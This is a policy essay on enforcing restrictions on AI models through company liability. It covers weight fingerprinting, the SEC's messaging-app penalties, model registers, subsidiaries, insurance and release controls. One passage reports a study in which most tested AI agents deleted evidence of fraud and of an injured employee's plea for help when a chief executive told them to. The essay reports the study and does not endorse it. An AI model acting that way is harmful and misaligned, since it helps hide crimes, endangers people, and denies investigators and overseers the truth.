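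If the company has to hand over the model file, an investigator can compare the weights directly. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, did this for more than 110 pairs of open-weight models. A language model consists of layers, each containing several large grids of numbers. For each grid *W*, they calculated its overall magnitude:

*t*(*W*) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

The σ's are the grid's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. The magnitude equals the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in the grid, so it is quick to compute. Listing the magnitudes from the first layer to the last gives a profile of the model, and the test measures how closely two profiles correlate.

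Models adapted from the same base had very similar profiles, and the scores separated them perfectly from models that only belonged to the same series, such as two sizes of Qwen. Telling models in the same series from unrelated ones was harder, but the scores still did better at it than earlier methods. Enforcing a ban on one particular model requires only the first comparison, while enforcing a ban on everything a developer makes may also require the second.

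Modifying a model weakens all of these tests. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy retraining can leave too little similarity to detect. Like Zhang and colleagues, they also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) tested another comparison of weights on 29 pairs and lists larger models, merged models and chance matches in big collections as open problems.

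Composer 2 would be a hard case. Cursor says only about a quarter of the computing work behind it came from Kimi. Kimi K2.5 also has about a trillion parameters, more than 70 times as many as the largest model in the Stemma trial.

### Using the tests in an audit

Even if a test wrongly flags only 1% of innocent suppliers, the share of accusations that are false depends heavily on how many of the tested companies are guilty. Suppose a regulator uses Stemma on 1,000 products, 20 of which contain a restricted model. The test would flag about 18 of the 20, but also about 10 of the other 980, so more than a third of the resulting accusations would be false. If the regulator tested only products that insiders had reported, and 300 of 1,000 contained the model, the test would correctly flag about 263 and wrongly flag seven, so fewer than 3% of the accusations would be false.

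The tests are therefore best used after a tip or a suspicious record has pointed to a particular company. An outsider can test a publicly sold product, and a match would justify asking the supplier for its files. If a contract or court order requires the supplier to provide them, the investigator can compare the weights and look for the download in the logs. A negative result could also help an innocent supplier, although heavy modification of the model could produce the same result.

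A match shows where a model came from, but not who installed it, whether anyone used it on a government contract, or what the company was running last year. Zhang and colleagues say nobody should base an enforcement decision on their test alone, and recommend combining it with development records and other technical evidence.

### The messaging-app cases

A regulator can avoid some of these problems by requiring companies to keep records and punishing them if the records are missing. American financial regulators did this on a very large scale when bank employees used WhatsApp and other messaging apps for work.

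Securities firms must keep their business communications for at least three years and supervise their staff to prevent violations (CFO Dive). The SEC applied these rules to messages on employees' own phones, including those sent through WhatsApp, iMessage and Signal (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications*, 2024). The firms had no copies of many of these messages. Failing to keep a message was itself the violation, so the SEC did not have to find out what the message had said or show that it concealed a fraud.

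In late 2021, JPMorgan became the first large bank to pay, agreeing to $200 million in penalties split between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives and has similar rules. The SEC had asked the bank for documents in other investigations and received incomplete answers because nobody had searched employees' phones.

The SEC then began an industry-wide inquiry. It had firms collect messages from the phones of a sample of staff, including senior managers, and found violations almost everywhere. Many supervisors had broken the rule themselves. At Wells Fargo, a head of one investment banking unit had sent or received more than 1,000 such messages.

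Settlements followed in large groups. American Banker's *SEC's latest WhatsApp probe nets $393M from LPL, RayJay and more* reports that the round after JPMorgan's totaled $1.8 billion. According to Legal Dive, 11 firms agreed in August 2023 to pay the two regulators $549 million, including $125 million from Wells Fargo to the SEC. A year later, 26 firms agreed to pay the SEC $392.75 million. They also admitted the facts and agreed to hire independent consultants to review their policies (Seward & Kissel (2024)). American Banker put the total by then at more than $3 billion, which probably includes the CFTC's penalties.

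Firms that reported themselves usually paid much less:

| SEC settlements | Firms that reported themselves | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $2.5 million | $8 million to $35 million |
| February 2024 | $1.25 million | $8 million to $16 million |
| August 2024 | $1.6 million to $5.5 million | $400,000 to $50 million |

The first row comes from Reed Smith's *Latest crackdown on ephemeral messaging highlights benefit of self-reporting*, the second from Mayer Brown's *WhatsApp All Over Again* (2024), and the third from Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC enforcement sweep regarding off-channel communications net 26 more settlements*. The firms differed in size and in how badly they had broken the rules, so the gap in penalties overstates the discount for self-reporting. In August 2024, at least one firm that had not self-reported paid less than any of the three that had. But in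 September 2024, the investment bank Qatalyst, which had self-reported and made substantial efforts to comply, paid no penalty (BenefitsPRO (2024)).

Critics objected that the SEC was collecting enormous sums without showing that investors had lost money, and that even a careful firm can't stop every employee from sending a text. Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, used the Qatalyst case to call for a different approach. The SEC's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, argued that missing records can hide evidence from investigators. His argument is strongest for JPMorgan, where this had happened.

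The SEC announced $63 million in settlements with 12 more firms in January 2025. Uyeda became acting chairman a week later, and the SEC does not appear to have brought a comparable round of cases since.

The cases clearly changed how some firms handled compliance. Before approaching the SEC, the investment bank PJT Partners had tested and installed an app to keep employees' messages on approved channels, increased training, and given staff an easy way to hand over messages they had already sent. This account comes from *New year, same SEC as 12 firms hit with $63 million* by Global Relay, which sells message archiving. At least nine firms reported themselves between 2023 and January 2025, whereas none of the 36 organizations in the sentencing figures for fiscal 2025 received credit for doing so. The firms in the messaging cases had good reason to expect an investigation, because they could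 see that the SEC was working its way through their industry.

It is much less certain that bankers stopped sending these messages. A firm can count only the messages it has archived, and some employees may have become more careful about deleting the others.

### A record-keeping rule for AI models

A similar rule for AI could require a company to keep a register of every model it runs for work, listing each model's source, hash and the person who approved it, and to retain the access logs for a few years. An investigator who found an unlisted model on the engineering firm's servers could then prove a violation without showing that the model came from DeepSeek or that anyone had used it on a government contract. Deleting the logs early would also be a violation.

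Investigators would still need some evidence under the rule. The SEC knew that bankers talk to each other all day, so an archive with few messages from a busy trader was suspicious, and the other person in a conversation often had a copy. But a register that omits a private model looks the same as a complete one, so an investigator would need a tip, a search or an invoice to discover the omission.

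The penalty for missing records also has to be fairly close to the penalty for using the model. If proven use of DeepSeek costs the engineering firm $2 million and missing logs cost it $100,000, the firm will delete the logs. But a $2 million penalty for every incomplete register would be harsh on a company that forgot to list a harmless translation tool. One solution would be a small fine for an honest mistake and a large one for deliberately deleting records or leaving out a model managers knew about.

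A register is also a form of monitoring, so companies would need some credit for violations they find and report themselves. The messaging cases suggest that a large and visible penalty discount can persuade firms to come forward, at least while they believe the regulator would investigate them anyway.

### Shadow AI

The bankers used messaging apps mostly for convenience, though their employers had usually forbidden it. The same thing happens with *shadow AI*, which means AI tools that employees use at work without their employer's approval.

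Surveys suggest that employees often use AI without their employer's approval. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Nearly half of the employees who used AI admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy, and more than half had presented its work as their own. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's *2024 Work Trend Index*, a survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, 78% of those who used AI at work said they brought their own tools.

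KPMG sells advice on AI and Microsoft sells approved AI tools, so both benefit from figures that make employers worry about unapproved ones. An employee who brings an AI tool to work also may not be breaking any rule. Most importantly, the surveys mainly concern chatbots such as ChatGPT, which anyone can open in a browser. Installing an open-weight model on a company server takes more skill and usually some access rights, so probably far fewer employees have done it. On the other hand, people may not admit to breaking the rules even in an anonymous survey.

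Employers can't easily discover this use from the finished work. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers, 2025), a study of AI policies at European news organizations and universities, concludes that an organization currently can't detect AI use that breaks its policy, particularly when an employee doesn't disclose it. A policy that relies on checking employees' work for signs of AI is therefore nearly unenforceable. Logs of what employees install and which websites they visit are more useful, but they miss anything done on a personal phone or laptop.

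### Company decisions and employees' unapproved use

An employer can be liable for a restricted model whether its managers chose it or an employee installed it without asking. But the two cases deserve different penalties, and the records will usually show which one occurred.

If the engineering firm chose DeepSeek, the investigator will probably find a budget, tests comparing rival models, messages between managers, and a shared server. If one engineer installed it alone, there might be only a single copy on a laptop and no sign that anyone else knew. A firm that chose the model weighed the savings against the risk, so only a penalty larger than the savings will deter it. If the engineer acted alone, the firm may have gained very little, and a heavy fine would mostly punish it for failing to notice.

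Many cases will fall between the two. A manager may see the monthly AI bill drop by 80% and decide not to ask why. An engineer may tell a team leader about using the forbidden model, and the leader may like the results and tell no one else. The SEC dealt with this partly by looking at supervisors' own conduct. A bank could hardly blame disobedient staff when its department heads were sending the same kind of messages. A firm is in the same position if its engineering director uses the forbidden model every day.

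What the firm did beforehand should also count. If it banned DeepSeek, offered a reasonable alternative, checked its servers and removed the model when it turned up, it did most of what a regulator could ask. But a firm that only mentioned the ban in its staff handbook, while cutting the budget for approved models, should have expected somebody to download a free one.

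## Where organizational liability does not reach

The engineering firm is hard to inspect but easy to punish, because it has money, an address within reach of the courts, and employees who know what runs on its servers. Many users of restricted models lack at least one of these, and some harms are too large for any penalty to match.

### Individuals, criminals and foreign users

A person who runs a model at home, for private purposes, has no employer to fine, no government contract to lose and no colleagues to report the use. Sexual deepfakes show how persistent such people can be. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that a community of users archived more than 5,000 image models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, whose rules forbid sexual content made without consent. Some of the models stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

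*Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, found that copies of these models routinely appear on several platforms. Their makers also sell images and offer to train models for customers. Some of this activity is commercial, but an enforcer would have to find the sellers before fining them. Criminals who use a model for fraud or extortion already risk prison, so a further penalty for choosing a forbidden model would add little deterrence.

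A foreign company is easier to reach if it wants customers in the country that imposes the rule. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act covers providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and systems whose outputs people use there. A government can also make a domestic buyer responsible for what its foreign supplier did. Neither approach affects a foreign company that sells only in its own country, and a foreign army or intelligence service has no reason to fear another country's courts.

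### Small firms and subsidiaries

A company that enforcers can locate can still avoid most of a fine by running the model through a subsidiary with few assets. Suppose the engineering firm sets up a subsidiary with $50,000 in assets. The subsidiary runs DeepSeek and sells the finished code to its parent at a low price, so the parent gets the $400,000 a year that the model saves. A $2 million fine on the subsidiary would collect only $50,000, so the arrangement would be profitable even if the enforcer were certain to discover it.

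In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, the economists Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this behaviour in industries where the work can make people ill many years later. Large damages give a company a reason to avoid paying, and the long delay gives it time to find a way, for example by leaving the hazardous tasks to separate small firms. Ringleb and Wiggins examined the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. Safety regulation and much else in American industry also changed in those years, so liability may not explain all of the effect.

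A later test, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002), gave a more mixed result. It compared accidental pollution in American states that adopted strict liability for polluters at different times. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe overall, but in states that had it, smaller firms were associated with more releases. Small firms may have specialized in riskier production because they had less to lose, though according to the paper their number had not necessarily grown. So liability can shift risk towards small firms and still reduce total risk.

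The evidence about subsidiaries is firmer. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) examines a Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions at those subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more. Another study, summarized in the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*, associated each extra layer of corporate structure with 39% more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence, because companies with dirtier plants may have more reason to add layers.

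A company could separate an AI model from the rest of its business far more easily than it could separate a chemical plant, because it only has to move a file and a server. Many AI companies are small to begin with. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that early-stage companies with limited funds provide much of today's AI legal help, and that a serious mistake could cost far more than they own.

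The best answer is to make the richer company responsible for the work it buys. If the engineering firm has to certify that neither it nor its suppliers used DeepSeek on a government project, it can no longer avoid liability by buying the work from a subsidiary. This works only if a customer or regulator asks for the certification.

### Firms where AI agents do the work

Enforcement through tips depends on somebody knowing about the violation. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers in their sample worked for the organization they reported. The median organization had about 38,000 employees. They drew the cases from lists of notable whistleblowers, which probably favour large organizations, and the BSA received plenty of tips about small ones. But even at a small firm, a tip requires at least one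 employee who has seen the violation.

AI agents could reduce the number of people who know about a violation. Suppose 20 colleagues know that their engineering firm uses DeepSeek, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If agents take over most of the work and only two people know, the chance falls to about 10%.

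An agent might also destroy the evidence. In *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026), 16 models monitored staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm. An employee discovered fraud, confronted the chief executive, then sent a message from the basement, injured and asking for help. The chief executive told the agent to delete that employee's messages. Each model ran the scenario ten times, and 12 of the 16 deleted evidence in at least half of their runs. The other four never did, and one of them, GPT-5.2, tried to get help every time.

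This was a single scenario, in which the agent had instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. Rivasseau ran it in January 2026, and newer models may behave differently. In 85 of the 160 runs, the model also explained in writing why it was deleting evidence of a crime. If a company had to keep its agents' logs, those explanations could be more useful to an investigator than a reluctant witness.

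*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) proposes that agents should be able to report wrongdoing themselves. Such agents could replace some of the lost informants, but the company chooses which agents it uses. A firm with something to hide would pick one that stays silent, or retrain an open-weight model to do so.

Agents can also decide which other models to use. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes experiments in which coding agents had to add an AI feature to a program and could choose the supplier. Anthropic's Claude Code chose Anthropic in more than 80% of runs, and OpenAI's Codex almost always chose OpenAI. Without the Claude Code software, the same Claude model chose Anthropic only 22% of the time. A default setting in a purchased tool can therefore determine which model a company uses without any employee considering the choice. The experiments involved two American suppliers,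 so they don't show how often an agent would pick a restricted model.

Many companies already combine models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 59% of the deployed agents in its survey coordinated more than one. Some services switch models automatically to save money or work around an outage. In *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, Schmalbach (2026) checked the documentation of eight platforms and serving programs. Several reported part of the route, such as the final model used, but none gave customers a portable record of the full route behind each answer. Schmalbach proposes a "route receipt" to provide this record.

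If a law punishes only knowing violations, a company could say that no human knew which model its AI agent had chosen. Legislators could close this gap by treating an agent's choice as the company's own. That would be reasonable, because an employer can control an agent more tightly than a person. It can give the agent a list of permitted models, block all others and record each request. A company that takes these precautions might have fewer unnoticed violations than one that relies on its staff to follow a written policy. But if its managers want to use a restricted model, agents let them do so with fewer people knowing.

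### Harm from a single violator

When a business copied a program, the publisher lost roughly the price of a licence. If 95% of businesses paid, the publisher still received most of its money and could tolerate the loss. Whether 95% compliance is enough for an AI rule depends on how much harm the remaining 5% could do.

Suppose 1,000 companies would like to use a restricted model, and each one that uses it has a 1% chance a year of causing an accident. In one case the accident is a data leak that costs $10 million. In the other it is a disaster that kills a great many people. If *n* companies break the rule and *h* is the yearly chance of an accident at each, the chance of at least one accident in a year is

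1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

| Compliance | Violators | Average yearly cost of data leaks | Yearly chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $100 million | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 50 | $5 million | 39% |
| 99% | 10 | $1 million | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1 | $100,000 | 1% |

For data leaks, 95% compliance prevents $95 million of $100 million in harm, and catching the last 50 violators may cost more than it saves. For disasters, the same compliance rate leaves a 39% chance of one each year and makes one almost certain over ten years. Even a single violator would create a risk of nearly 10% over the decade.

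The result depends on the assumed 1% risk per violator. If each violator had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, 50 of them would create a yearly risk of about 0.005%, and liability might be good enough. But the example also treats all companies as equally dangerous. Penalties work best on cautious companies with a lot to lose, so the remaining users are likely to be the most careless ones and any who want to cause harm. If a terrorist group is the main danger, persuading 950 ordinary companies to give up the model barely reduces the risk.

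Larger penalties don't help when a company can't pay them. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would exceed the company's assets and insurance, making it judgment-proof. A government can instead fine companies for running the model at all, before it causes harm. Companies can pay such a fine, but some will still break the rule.

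### Lawful uses and small businesses

Raising penalties to deter the last few violators also discourages lawful use. Suppose a company has a lawful use for a model that is worth $150,000 a year, but sees a 10% chance that the regulator will interpret the rule broadly and fine it. With a $1 million fine, the expected cost is $100,000, so the company keeps the model. With a $2 million fine, the expected cost is $200,000, so the company stops using it. Contractors that removed Claude from their private work as well as their government work may have reasoned this way.

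Insurers can add to this caution. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from CSIS, a Washington research institute, more than 60 insurers filed that year to exclude AI from their policies, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Most existing policies still covered AI. CSIS argues that many businesses effectively can't do what they can't insure. New liability for using the wrong model would give insurers another reason to stop covering AI, and they might exclude all of it because they can't tell the models apart.

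Small businesses would probably bear much of the burden, as they did in the BSA's settlements. A $20,000 inventory of models is a minor expense for a company with 1,000 engineers but a serious one for a company with five. A regulator could reduce the burden by publishing a list of forbidden models, answering questions in advance, and giving small companies a warning and time to remove a model before fining them. Warnings would weaken deterrence somewhat, because a company that expects one can use the model until the warning arrives.

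### Hosts, repositories and customer checks

Most people who run AI models depend on a company to store the model files or rent them hardware. Making these companies liable is the main proposal for reaching individuals, criminals and short-lived firms, since a repository such as Hugging Face has assets and an address even if its users don't. Gorwa and Veale (2023) studied incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They call such sites *model marketplaces* and consider them unusually difficult to moderate, because a model can contain illegal content and is also a tool with many possible uses.

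Repositories could do more. A July 2026 letter to Hugging Face, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, cites tests by the watchdog group AI Forensics in which seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools on the site readily undressed a photograph of a clothed woman. The Next Web reports that only 3% of the tools the group audited moderated their own output. It also reports that recent bans in Europe target "nudifier" apps, while the underlying model remains available for the next app.

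The re-uploaded deepfake models show that removal from one site isn't enough. *Monet* recommends that repositories share the hashes of models they have removed and track copies elsewhere. Sharing hashes would stop people from re-uploading identical files but not modified ones. Searching model descriptions will miss a model whose maker conceals its purpose. A host that earns nothing from a free download has little reason to defend a lawful model against a complaint, so strict liability would lead hosts to remove too much. A duty to act within a few days of a credible notice would be a better compromise, though it would leave the model available until somebody complains.

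Cloud companies could also check who their customers are before renting them powerful hardware. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to do this for foreign customers. Checks would help most with the largest models, which few people can run at home. They would also make it harder for a company to close after a fine and return under a new name. But determined customers can get past weak checks. The Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of misusing Claude had used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Cloud companies also can't tell from a customer's identity which model the customer is running.

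### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance is meant to cover harm that companies can't pay for themselves, and the best evidence for it comes from oil and gas. In 2001, Texas began requiring drillers to insure against environmental damage they could not afford. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms' environmental records improved substantially and that these firms produced less. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger firms with better records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) adds that violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but not large ones, and that the drillers with the worst records left the market.

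The requirement did not solve everything. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's Orphaned Well Count Continues to Grow* reports that by April 2026 Texas had more than 12,000 abandoned wells with no solvent owner, 37% more than a year earlier. Larger companies had been selling their old wells to ever smaller ones, some of which failed to plug them. Insurance against accidents doesn't necessarily cover costs that arise when a business ends, such as plugging its wells.

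An insurance requirement can't reveal a hidden model by itself, because an insurer has as much trouble finding one as the regulator does. CSIS writes that AI insurers can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Texas insurers, by contrast, could base a premium on a driller's finances and safety record. An AI insurer could demand server scans before selling a policy, but a company that expects to fail the scan may prefer to go uninsured and hope that nobody notices.

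In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurance to repeat the failures of cyber insurance. Cyber insurers lacked data on attacks because companies kept them secret. They assessed customers with questionnaires that missed important technical details, and usually set premiums by revenue or industry, so companies with better security got little discount. They also supplied lawyers who sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong. Schwarcz and Wolff think liability for AI could similarly lead insurers to reduce their customers' legal exposure without making AI systems safer. They prefer mandatory reporting of risks and incidents, which would at least produce the missing data.

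Their criticism is strongest for catastrophic risks, which have no history of claims. The most developed reply is Trout (2025), *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Trout accepts that a broad insurance requirement could make companies less careful, and instead proposes a narrow one for a few leading developers, covering only catastrophes. A single specialist insurer, ideally jointly owned by the developers, would cover all of them. It would not have to lower its standards to win customers, and each developer would have a reason to care about the others' safety. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

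The plan addresses the complaint about competition better than the complaint about data. It also wouldn't affect the engineering firm, because it covers developers and not the businesses that use their models. Coverage limits are another obstacle. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and it suggests that the government could cover the largest losses, as it does for nuclear accidents. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that owes nothing for the harm it causes has nothing to insure.

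### Developer liability

Holding the developer liable would help when the user is poor or anonymous. A developer usually has more money than the people who misuse its model, and it can add safeguards before anyone else has a copy. Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that publishing a model for free should not exempt the developer from liability. Choi sees no reason why generosity should excuse carelessness, and compares such an exemption to the discredited rule that once protected charities from lawsuits.

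Apart from the developer's limited assets, the main objection to liability is that other people may have caused the harm. If someone removes an open-weight model's safeguards and uses it for a crime, the developer will blame that person. Courts could still hold the developer responsible if the removal was cheap and predictable, but each case would be expensive to argue. A foreign developer with no American assets might ignore a judgment.

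One supporter of developer liability, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, would make it the centrepiece of AI policy but says that it can't by itself solve public-good problems such as too little safety research. A company that discovers a better safeguard pays the whole cost of the research, but its competitors can copy the result, so companies will do less of this research than society needs.

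Noema proposes punitive damages for harms that no company could pay for. A court adds these to compensation for the victim's loss to punish the defendant. To influence a developer before a catastrophe, a court would have to award them after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. This would give developers a reason to avoid near misses, but only if one happens before the disaster. By contrast, Schwarcz and Wolff note that California's SB 53 limits a company's penalties to $1 million, even if over 50 people die or the losses exceed $1 billion.

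### Controls before release

Controls before release are the only addition here that deals directly with the single violator. A government or developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and, if it finds any, keeps the weights private. Because people can't download the model, nobody has to identify the 50 companies that would have broken a rule against using it. The developer can still offer the model as a hosted service and refuse dangerous requests.

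A release rule that covered every capable model would make it harder for legitimate users to get round refusals by hosted models. For example, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the break-in it suffered, and OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* draws a lesson about control from that refusal. A release rule should therefore apply only to models whose worst plausible use is far more serious than an ordinary crime.

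The case for these controls rests mostly on reasoning, because nobody can measure disasters that didn't happen. The controls can fail if the tests miss an ability, if someone steals the weights, or if a developer in another country publishes a similar model. Countries would need an agreement to deal with foreign developers, and each would want to check that the others were keeping it.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance with AI rules, including security features inside AI chips, devices that monitor the traffic or power use of data centres, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They conclude that governments could eventually verify compliance with confidence. For now, a violator could probably evade the checks that rely on hardware. The methods could help verify that a developer tested a large model before releasing it widely, but not that a small company has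 deleted its copy.

### Which restrictions suit the method

Organizational liability works best when the users are established companies, several people in each company know which model it uses, and the harm is roughly proportional to the number of violations.

| Restriction | Fit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Named models banned from work for a government or large customer | Good | Contractors sign a promise and have business to lose |
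| Named models banned from power grids, hospitals and similar systems | Good for large operators | The operators are few and easy to find, but small ones may need help to pay for replacements |
| All business use of one country's models banned | Fair | Large companies would mostly comply, but small firms and subsidiaries could evade the ban, and some companies would drop lawful uses |
| Limits on which models AI agents may call | Fair | Companies can block and log an agent's choices, but few people would notice a deliberate violation |
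| Products banned if a restricted model helped to make them | Poor | The finished product rarely shows which model its makers used |
| Abusive images banned | Poor for private users | Individuals make many of them, so hosts and criminal law matter more |
| Models banned because one user could cause mass harm | Poor on its own | A few violators are too many |

One model can belong in several rows. Liability is a sensible way to keep a Chinese open-weight model out of contractors' systems, even if some contractors cheat, but it would do very little to stop criminals from using the same model for cyberattacks.
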